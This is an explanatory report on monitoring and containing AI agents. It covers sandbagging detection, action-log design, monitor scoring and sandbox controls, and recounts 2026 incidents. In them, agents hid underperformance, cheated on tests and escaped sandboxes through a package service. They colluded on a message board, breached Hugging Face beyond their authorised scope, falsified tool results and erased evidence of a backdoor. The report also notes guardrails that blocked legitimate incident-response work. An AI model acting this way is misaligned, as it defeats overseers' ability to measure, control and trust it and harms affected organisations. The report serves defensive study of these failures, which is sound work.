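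Astra can affect measurements of its monitorability too. On a set of impossible coding tasks, a monitor caught fewer of Astra's hacks when OpenAI told the model to be less monitorable than when it told the model to be more monitorable. Sol's results barely changed. A misaligned model with this ability could mislead evaluators about how well their monitors work.

Open refusals are easier to adjust for than hidden sandbagging. Astra scored 55.78% on a test of 322 virology questions after refusing some of them. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate of 63.11%. This adjustment doesn't work for hidden sandbagging, because evaluators can't tell which wrong answers were deliberate, and counting every suspicious one as correct would push every model's score towards 100%.

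### Comparing matched tasks

Paired comparisons like those used to test conduct can also reveal hidden underperformance. The evaluator gives a model equivalent tasks with different descriptions and only needs to compare the scores.

In an invented example, an evaluator randomly divides 100 programming tasks of similar difficulty into two groups of 50. The instructions describe one group as routine software maintenance and the other as a test of dangerous cyber capability. The tools, time limits and grading are the same. The model solves 40 tasks in the maintenance group and 10 in the cyber group.

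The success rates are 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 60 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and each group has n tasks, the 95% interval for the gap is approximately:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This gives 0.60 ± 0.157, or about 44 to 76 percentage points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, and because the division was random, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain it either. The evaluator can conclude that the description affected performance and that 20% is a poor estimate of what the model can do.

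The gap doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead anyone, and neither do Astra's lower scores on coding tasks framed as safety research. The model may have looked for security flaws because of the description, when the task needed an ordinary repair. The motive matters less for estimating capability, because the higher score is the better guide whatever the motive.

Now suppose the model solves 10 tasks in each group. The interval runs from −16 to +16 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. More importantly, the model might be able to solve 40 in each group and be holding back on both. It would do this if it had recognised both groups as tests, or if it always hid a particular skill. More tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't reveal that the model was holding back equally on both groups.

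The post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two Anthropic models in a honeypot environment where they could cheat. Some runs included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding this line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

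Fable 5.2's cheating rate therefore depended heavily on whether the model was told about the benchmark, at least in this environment. The work took only a couple of days, and the post calls it tentative. Other wordings might have smaller effects, since peralice chose this line because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the other environments in a wider honeypot benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws. A clean record on honeypots may therefore be better evidence that a model recognises honeypots than that it doesn't cheat.

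Evaluators can vary the monitoring in the same way, by running identical tasks with and without a notice that the model is being monitored. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), UK AISI reported in December 2026 that models sometimes perform differently when monitored. The article's examples are mostly about models' awareness of being tested or monitored. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

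Those examples make the institute's finding more plausible, but they don't show how much performance changed or in which direction. The 96% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43% for the same model, because considering the possibility of a test is a much lower bar than letting it shape a decision.

### Other checks on a suspicious score

Evaluators can also check whether a model's results are consistent. To take control of a browser, an agent usually has to trigger a flaw first. If it can complete the whole attack but repeatedly fails when asked only to trigger the same kind of flaw, the low score on the easier task is suspicious. A model that isn't holding back also tends to fail hard questions more often than easy ones, so a model that misses many easy questions but gets hard ones right is worth investigating.

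Inconsistent results are weak evidence that a model is holding back, though, because real skills can be very uneven. Astra's low score for evasion in Irregular's tests, for example, could easily reflect a real weakness. A capable model could also hold back while keeping its results consistent, by working out which questions a weaker model would miss and getting only those wrong.

A more forceful check is to train a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and test it on new tasks. If five examples raise its score from 20% to 80%, the model probably already had most of the skill and wasn't using it, since so few examples are unlikely to teach the whole skill.

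An honest model might also improve after training if it had misunderstood the format or hadn't known which tool to use. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by giving the same training to an older model they believe is weaker and comparing the gains. But they need permission to train the model, which outsiders often lack. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been too short or too different from the test to bring it out.

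Later results can also show that a test underestimated a model, as when the model fails a kind of task before release but users then find that it does the same kind of task well. To make sandbagging a serious explanation, an evaluator would have to rerun the old test with the same model version, tools and computing budget, since a change in any of these could also explain the better result. This check comes too late to influence the original release decision.

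Auditors can search for hidden behaviour more directly. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found some models that removed validation checks blocking their progress, and others that tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data or fabricated records without telling the user. Each failure involved an act that an auditor could see, but a skill that a model never uses is harder to find.

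Auditors have also practised on models that researchers gave hidden goals. Jordan Taylor, the lead researcher on *Loss of Oversight*, personally thinks auditors can usually find such goals if the model is aware of them, for example by examining its internal activity or by writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. Taylor warned that oversight may be unusually easy now compared with later. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, because researchers chose it and know the model has it.

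## What can a monitor find in the action log alone?

An action-only monitor's only information about a run is the action log. If an agent deletes a database and the log omits the command, even an excellent monitor will classify the run as harmless. A company that can't read its agents' reasoning therefore has to make sure the log records what they do before it chooses a monitor.

### What belongs in the log

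A list of commands is not enough. In the invented example of the invoicing service, which an agent repaired with an administrator's password, the company could judge the repair only by comparing the commands with its own rules. To allow that comparison, a log should contain:

- the instructions the agent received, including the limits of its authorised scope
- every tool call in full, with the time, the account the agent used and the permissions that account had
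- every tool result, including errors and refusals
- every request for approval and the reply, with a note of whether a person or a program sent it
- the version of the model, and the logs of any subagents it started

A monitor can't recognise a workaround unless the log includes refused requests, which are easy to leave out because nothing happened. An agent that opens a document in a shared folder looks innocent unless the log also records that it had just been denied access to the same document elsewhere. The log also needs to include the source of any approval, because Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission in UK AISI's supply-chain test.

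Even a complete list of tool calls can leave out much of what an agent did. An agent can write a program and start it with one command, and the program may then change thousands of files. The log would contain the program and the command but might not show what the program did. Records from the operating system and the network can provide the missing information. In July 2026, AISI discovered the incident in its own cyber testing after its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes another case, in which a faulty set-up had made a task impossible. The model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems through an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert.

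A company can also lose track of whole runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but did not cover a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Numbering every run and checking that each number has a log would help prevent this, as would comparing the logs with an independent record such as the computing bill.

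### Who should write it

The agent should neither write its own record nor be able to edit it. In the UK incident, an agent running Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. When a bystander publicly warned about the code, the agent denied that it was malicious and replaced the project's record of its changes to erase the evidence, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It also used a second account to vouch for its own work. A monitor that relied on the public record would have read the agent's edited version.

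凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. Without access to it, OpenAI would have depended much more on storing the records where the agents could not alter them.

The software that carries out the tool calls is a better choice for writing the log, because every request and result already passes through it. It can copy each request to storage outside the sandbox before carrying it out, so an action that breaks the logging software still leaves a trace. The agent's accounts should have no permission to change or delete anything in that storage.

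A company can also make later changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. If Eᵢ is the i-th entry in the log and H is the hash function, the software stores this fingerprint with the entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so anyone who altered entry 40 would have to recalculate its fingerprint and every later one. If the company regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a separate system, the recalculated chain won't match the copy. The mismatch reveals that someone changed the log, but it doesn't reveal the original text or any action the software never recorded.

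### From the log to a flag

The monitor reads the log and produces a suspicion score, and the company chooses a threshold above which a run receives a flag. METR tested this process in a prototype it described in January 2026:

1. An agent receives a main task, such as looking up an election result. In some runs it also receives a side task, such as installing a program with a known security weakness, and has to complete it without alerting the monitor.
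2. The monitor sees the main task and the transcript but not the instructions for the side task. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the run deserves a flag.
3. METR applies the monitor to innocent runs, in which the agent had only the main task, and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of them.
4. METR then counts the runs in which the agent completed the side task without getting a flag.

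The threshold can be far below 0.5, and for one pairing of agent and monitor it was 0.12. In one of the agent's runs, the monitor detected some odd activity but rated it harmless, with a score of 0.03, so it missed the side task. METR found it relatively common for monitors to describe the unwanted behaviour accurately but not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

METR also tested how much seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it in 52% of runs on average without its reasoning and in 80% with it. METR's summary gives the gain as more than 50 percentage points, but these figures differ by only 28 points. METR probably meant a relative increase, since 80 is about 54% more than 52.

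Access to reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out the useful parts, but monitors also caught this model very often without the summaries.

Monitors that could not see the reasoning missed the side task more often when the agent was more capable relative to the monitor. A company that saves money by having an old model monitor its newest agent should therefore expect to miss more. The size of this effect is uncertain because METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. Few of the agents used sophisticated strategies to hide their actions, so the 52% catch rate might be too high for agents that are better at hiding them. But METR had not put much effort into improving the monitors' performance either.

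METR applied its monitors to finished runs. UK AISI describes preventing harm as a core use of monitors, but that requires a monitor to flag suspicious actions while the agent is still working. At that point the monitor has only part of the log, and an action that later steps would make suspicious may still look ordinary.

### Measuring what the reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compares action-only and full-context monitors with a third kind that sees the chain of thought but no tool calls or final answer. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in most of its tests.

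To score a monitor, researchers need some independent way of knowing what the agent did or why. OpenAI's paper uses three kinds of evaluation:

- **Intervention evaluations** change one thing in the agent's instructions and measure whether its behaviour changes. In one, the researchers add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical question. The monitor has to work out whether this influenced the answer.
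- **Process evaluations** use maths and physics problems with only a few known methods of solution. If the agent gets a hard-to-guess answer right, it almost certainly used one of those methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.
- **Outcome-property evaluations** use tasks in which the result itself reveals the conduct. If a coding task is impossible but the agent's code passes the tests, the agent must have tampered with the tests or otherwise cheated. The monitor has to detect this.

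The basic score for a monitor is:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the true-positive rate (recall), and TNR is the true-negative rate (1 minus the false-positive rate). A monitor that flags every run has perfect recall but a true-negative rate of zero, so it scores zero. A monitor that flags runs by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If one run in 100 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Some models also misbehave more often than others, so a monitor could have different accuracy on two models even if it is equally good at catching bad runs from both. OpenAI's score avoids these problems because it calculates the two rates separately, and neither depends on how common bad runs are.

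Intervention evaluations need a different version of recall, because the researchers can't tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model chooses a particular answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. Some of the 85% would have chosen that answer anyway. The smallest share of those answers that the hint must account for is:

R = (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 71%

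A monitor gets full credit for recall if it flags at least 71% of these answers as influenced by the hint. If it flags only 50%, its adjusted recall is 0.50 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.71. The complete score is:

g-mean² = adjusted recall × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

TNR₁ is the true-negative rate for runs where the model saw the hint but chose another answer, and TNR₀ is the rate for runs without the hint. Multiplying them prevents a monitor from getting a high score by recognising only the easier of the two kinds of harmless run. Process evaluations use recall alone, since an agent can apply the right method and still get the wrong answer because of an arithmetic error.

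Monitors given only the agent's actions got middling scores across the whole suite. Those given only its chain of thought did significantly better at every level of reasoning effort, and those given the full context generally did best. The researchers concluded that monitors with access only to actions, or only to short chains of thought, may not reliably detect misbehaviour.

If the main concern is harmful acts, the suite probably overstates the disadvantage of action-only monitors. It is often hard to tell from the final answer to a physics problem how it was reached, so an action-only monitor has almost no evidence to use in a process evaluation. It should do better when the misconduct is itself a tool call, such as altering a test.

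The advantage of reading the chain of thought also depends on what the agent writes there. The paper tested GPT-5 Thinking and other models from the same period or earlier. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to sandbag and evade detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on multiple-choice questions but missed most of Astra's.

Seeing the actions as well did not solve this problem, since OpenAI's production monitor missed more than half of Astra's sandbagging on software tasks.

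Reading the agent's reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss more violations. In the UK simulation, adding the reasoning to the action log raised the share of missed violations from 19% to 51%. The agent may have written a plausible excuse that the monitor accepted.

An evaluator who has both kinds of evidence can therefore run both an action-only monitor and a full-context monitor, and flag any run that either one flags. The combined system would miss no more than the better of the two, so in the UK simulation it would have missed at most 19%. Its false-positive rate could be as high as the sum of the two monitors' rates.

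### Why some acts incriminate themselves

How much an action should raise a monitor's suspicion depends on how often the same action occurs in honest work. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = P(action, if the agent is misbehaving) ÷ P(action, if it is working honestly)

Odds of misbehaviour afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct the spelling on a web page, and the agent deletes the site's backups. Honest agents almost never do this during such a task, so the deletion is strong evidence against the agent, and the log is enough to justify stopping it. The monitor doesn't have to establish a motive, because the company would want to stop a careless deletion as well as a malicious one.

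Sandbagging has a ratio close to 1. If an agent searches ten files for a security flaw and reports that it found nothing, it may have missed the flaw, or found it and chosen not to report it. Both explanations could produce the same commands and the same report, in which case even a better monitor could not distinguish them from the log alone.

Subtle sabotage is also hard to recognise, but it leaves work that can be tested. Suppose a bank asks an agent to write a program that holds every payment above £10,000 for review, and the program holds only those above £100,000. The agent may have typed an extra zero, misread the instructions or weakened the check on purpose, and the log would look the same in each case. The bank can still find the fault by testing the program with a payment of £20,000, and can fix it without knowing why the agent set the wrong threshold.

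A motive may become clearer over many runs. If the agent makes such errors much more often in fraud checks than in equally difficult work elsewhere, carelessness becomes a weaker explanation. The paired tests for sandbagging use the same reasoning, and both methods have the weakness that an agent will look merely unreliable if it spreads its errors evenly.

METR's prototype showed a similar pattern. GPT-5, acting as the monitor, almost always caught agents doing the longer and more obvious side tasks. Its failures tended to be in runs where the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and only had to write down a short answer. An agent that is good at solving problems without a chain of thought could do the same and leave no readable reasoning either.

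Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. Help Net Security reports that in UK AISI's cheating tests, models described their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time when asked. Taylor, giving a personal view, wrote that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, for example by reading the chain of thought or because the AI admits it. An evaluator who has only the action log cannot read the chain of thought, and the cheating tests suggest that admissions are unreliable.

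### The December sandbox test

UK AISI tested action-only monitoring directly by having models try to get out of simulated sandboxes. The monitor reviewed what the models did but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports these results for the sandbox with the weakest protection, published in December 2026:

| Model | Attempts that escaped without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Earlier models | Under 15% |
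| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% |
| "Derwent", a newer model from an undisclosed developer | 32% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it tried in 36% of the runs there and escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them all (0.36 × 0.45).

The 45% figure better indicates what the model could do if someone stopped it from refusing. The 16% figure is closer to how often the tested version would comply and succeed. Neither figure estimates how often Mythos 5.2 would escape during ordinary work without being asked. UK AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

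The 45% counts attempts in which the model escaped and the monitor raised no alarm, so it is not the monitor's miss rate. The other 55% includes attempts that failed as well as those the monitor caught. The monitor would have missed 45% of escapes if the model had escaped in every attempt, and 90% if it had escaped in only half of them. The increase since earlier models could therefore come partly from greater skill at escaping, even if the monitor was no worse at detecting escapes.

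The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. METR's strongest monitors almost always caught obvious side tasks that required more interaction with the environment. However, METR found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easy it is to monitor. The UK result suggests that a stronger sandbox helps the monitor, because an agent that has to take many unusual steps to escape leaves more evidence in the log.

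OpenAI's results look more favourable to action-only monitoring, since its monitors got middling scores overall, but the tests differed in several ways:

- **Behaviour.** OpenAI averaged its scores over many behaviours, including harmless ones such as which theorem a model used. The UK figures cover only escapes.
- **Effort to misbehave.** In many of OpenAI's tests, the models had no instruction to do anything wrong. The UK researchers had the models try to escape.
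- **Models.** OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking and its contemporaries. Mythos 5.2 is a much newer model.
- **Scoring.** OpenAI's score falls when a monitor flags harmless runs. The UK figure falls when an agent fails to escape, even if the monitor notices nothing.

Both test results could therefore be right. OpenAI's scores are more useful for comparing kinds of monitor across a range of behaviour, while the UK test is a better warning about a capable agent trying to escape a weak sandbox.

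OpenAI has also reported a much better result from its internal monitoring, which flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct. It is even weaker evidence about action-only monitoring, because the internal monitoring that OpenAI describes for Astra also covers chains of thought.

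### How many of the alarms are real?

A monitor that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms, because serious misconduct is rare in ordinary work. If a company ran its agents a million times and one run in 10,000 was bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 90 bad runs and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
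| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 998,900 |

The monitor raises about 1,090 alarms, of which only 90 are real. If b is the share of runs that are bad, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

Share of alarms that are real = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

This gives about 8.3%. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.001, or 900, but the odds beforehand were only 1 to 9,999. On OpenAI's measure, the same monitor would score 0.90 × 0.999, or about 0.90 out of 1. That score ignores how rare bad runs are, so it is useful for comparing monitors but not for estimating how many people a company needs to review the alarms.

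At this scale, the 5% false-positive rate in METR's prototype would produce about 50,000 false alarms per million runs, which would be unmanageable. With METR's 52% catch rate for GPT-5 without visible reasoning, only about one alarm in 960 would be real. A company would have to raise the alarm threshold, which would reduce the catch rate further.

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra alerts people who can stop the work, so frequent false alarms would interrupt the staff and the agents. AISI counted cheating attempts with a monitor tuned to reduce false positives, and accepted that it would miss some cases. This makes sense for a published count, which readers can treat as a minimum, but would be riskier for a monitor that had to prevent an attack.

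A company can reduce the number of flags people must review by having a second monitor check them first. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms in the invented example and discards 95% of the false ones, 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones remain, so about 62% of those that reach a person are real. But the system now misses 19 bad runs instead of 10.

Anthropic used two stages when it widened its search for incidents to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents as before and no others of similar or worse severity, or one incident for about every 2.3 million transcripts selected. People could not have read all 9.2 million, and most of the signs would have been innocent, since many agents have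 good reason to use the internet.

The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence of how many others it missed. A search with only 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time, assuming independent detections. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents before it began the wider search, so they were not a blind test.

Developers can get a better estimate by adding artificial attack transcripts and counting how many reach a human reviewer. GovAI recommends that companies publish this figure, along with the share of model outputs they monitor. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but a later filter may discard some before anyone sees them.

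The result will also depend on how well the evaluators prepare the attacks. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a monitor that could see both actions and reasoning missed at most 0.5% of successful harmful actions in standard test cases, but up to 23% in better-prepared ones.

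## What do access controls guarantee, and where have they failed?

Monitors miss some attacks, so the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach, which access controls limit. An agent with no route to the internet can't publish a company's files there, whether it is malicious, careless or mistaken about its instructions, and the company can rely on this without reading the agent's reasoning. But the guarantee holds only if the barrier works, and in 2026 agents reached real organisations from test environments that their developers believed were closed.

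### What each control limits

A company that wants an agent to repair its invoicing service, as in the earlier invented example, could start by putting the agent in a sandbox. The lightest kind is a container, which separates the agent's files and programs from others on the same machine but shares the machine's operating system with them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so the agent has more to break through. The agent can still wreck whatever is inside either kind of sandbox, so the company should give it a copy of the service to work on.

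Network restrictions control what the sandbox can contact. The safer design blocks everything except a short list of permitted destinations, since a list of forbidden ones will always be incomplete. Most useful work needs at least one permitted destination (programming agents, for example, usually have to download software packages), and each is a possible way out of the sandbox.

Credentials determine what the agent may do to the systems it can reach. If its password only lets it restart the invoicing service, the worst it can do with that password is restart the service at a bad moment. An administrator's password might let it delete the customer database. The company can also give each run its own credential that expires after an hour, so a stolen one soon stops working and the log shows which run used it.

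The company can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, but this works only for a small number of actions. Hugging Face's records of the July 2026 attack on it contain 17,613 actions, by Dubach's count, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would have taken about 147 hours. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to need approval, and the agent may take a harmful action that isn't on the list.

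Developers also have to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot shut it down. Protecting the weights does not limit what the model does through the tools its developer has given it.

A developer can restrict who may use a dangerous capability. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak programme for vetted users. These restrictions limit who can ask Astra for an attack, but they don't limit what Astra does on its own initiative while working for someone with access.

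Restrictions on cyber work can also stop people from getting help they urgently need. When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, it tried leading AI models, but their guardrails blocked work on malware and incident response, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face then used GLM, a family of openly available models.

### When the limit holds

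An access control limits harm whatever the agent intends, provided that people have configured it correctly, it covers every route, and the agent isn't skilled enough to break through it.

Covering every route is hard because routes can pass through other systems. The agent is contained only if there is no chain of systems, starting with the agent and ending outside, in which each can make the next do something. Blocking the sandbox's direct access to the internet isn't enough if the sandbox can send requests to a package service that can contact the internet.

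It is especially hard to judge whether a sandbox is strong enough for a cyber evaluation, because the evaluators are still finding out how good the model is at breaking into systems, often with its usual filters switched off. A model that can discover unknown flaws may also find one in the sandbox that no configuration check would have detected.

Several barriers are better than one if they fail independently. If an agent has probability p₁ of getting past the first, p₂ of getting past the second and p₃ of getting past the third, then:

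P(escape) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If three barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if they all rely on the same package service, a single flaw in it might defeat all three, and the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

The risk of an escape also grows with the number of agents. If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If agents can also share what they find, one escape may be enough to let many others out.

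### Testing a boundary before use

The easiest test is a configuration check. The company lists which destinations the sandbox may contact, which accounts the agent has and what each account may do, then compares the list with the actual settings. It should repeat this before every large batch of runs, because gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, as OpenAI notes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

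Settings can look right and still not work, so the next step is to test whether a program inside the sandbox can reach the outside. The tester runs a program in the sandbox that tries to contact an outside server the tester controls, first directly and then through every service the sandbox is allowed to use. If anything arrives at the server, there is a route out. The tester should also check whether two sandboxes can exchange a message, since agents that can cooperate may find flaws that neither would find alone.

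People who design a barrier tend to test the routes around it that they thought of. An independent reviewer, or a capable model attacking the sandbox with permission, may find others. If a reviewer finds none in two days, that is still weak evidence that agents with a week will find none.

The company should also rehearse a shutdown. Someone declares a harmless run out of control, and staff measure how long they take to stop every agent, cancel every credential and remove anything the agents left behind. The rehearsal shows whether the person on duty has the authority to stop an expensive run. The shutdown controls must also be somewhere the agents can't reach.

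### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure its models' maximum cyber skill, so it ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through an internal service that fetched them from outside. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared the same login for this service. Agents found unintended ways to use the service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

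This behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it couldn't open, and it tried unsuccessfully to get online through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account gives the sequence:

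| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
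| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and built a replacement; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

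The 27 June alert came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Monitoring of OpenAI's infrastructure produced that alert and those of 5 and 19 July, without anyone having to read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had enough evidence to stop the tests in June, but its staff treated the scanning as part of a hacking test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The replacement package service came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents regained internet access through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got there through the package service, so a reachability test that tried only the direct route would have passed.

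On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to others, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

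On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems and ran their own commands on one of its production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from that server to administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

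Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

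OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about a different attack, on its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July, nine days after agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

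The barrier left an indirect route through the package service, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service even after OpenAI had repaired it. The shared login made things worse by giving every affected run a place to start. The tests also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, they included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Removing tasks that may be impossible would be a simple way to give agents less reason to get around a sandbox, though evaluators can't always tell which tasks those are.

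### What the logs could not establish

The records from both companies show what the agents reached, which credentials they used and in what order. The message board also shows that they cooperated, because messages are actions and stay visible when the reasoning behind them is hidden. The agents' motives are less certain.

In July, before METR's findings, people outside OpenAI had to infer the agents' motives from their actions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". METR later read reasoning in which agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their authorised scope. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Fortune's suggestion doesn't fit what many of the agents wrote.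 Carreira may still be right, since an agent can avoid needless damage while knowing that it shouldn't be there.

Even with the agents' reasoning available, OpenAI and METR describe the motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model made these classifications and METR didn't check them in detail, so the evidence that both motives were common is stronger than the evidence about which was more often the main one.

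The agents' writing also explains behaviour that would be puzzling from the commands alone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, yet they carried on for days because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

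The agents' reasoning also showed a little restraint. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. METR searched for agents that considered alerting people and found between three and six, but none of them did so.

OpenAI and METR differ on whether the agents corrupted the evidence. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. They may be describing different records, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The alterations METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

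This weakens the argument for letting the software that runs tool calls write the log. If the agent can take over the machine that software runs on, the log may contain false results. The strongest evidence in this case came from comparing records held by two companies, because the agents would have had to alter both in the same way to avoid a mismatch.

### Other failures in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began the check on 23 July, suspended all cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that models had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or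 while interacting with it, and had broken into real systems.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That low rate is not very reassuring, because six runs were enough to breach three organisations. A small trial might also have missed the problem, since 1,000 runs at that rate would have only about a 4% chance of including even one such case.

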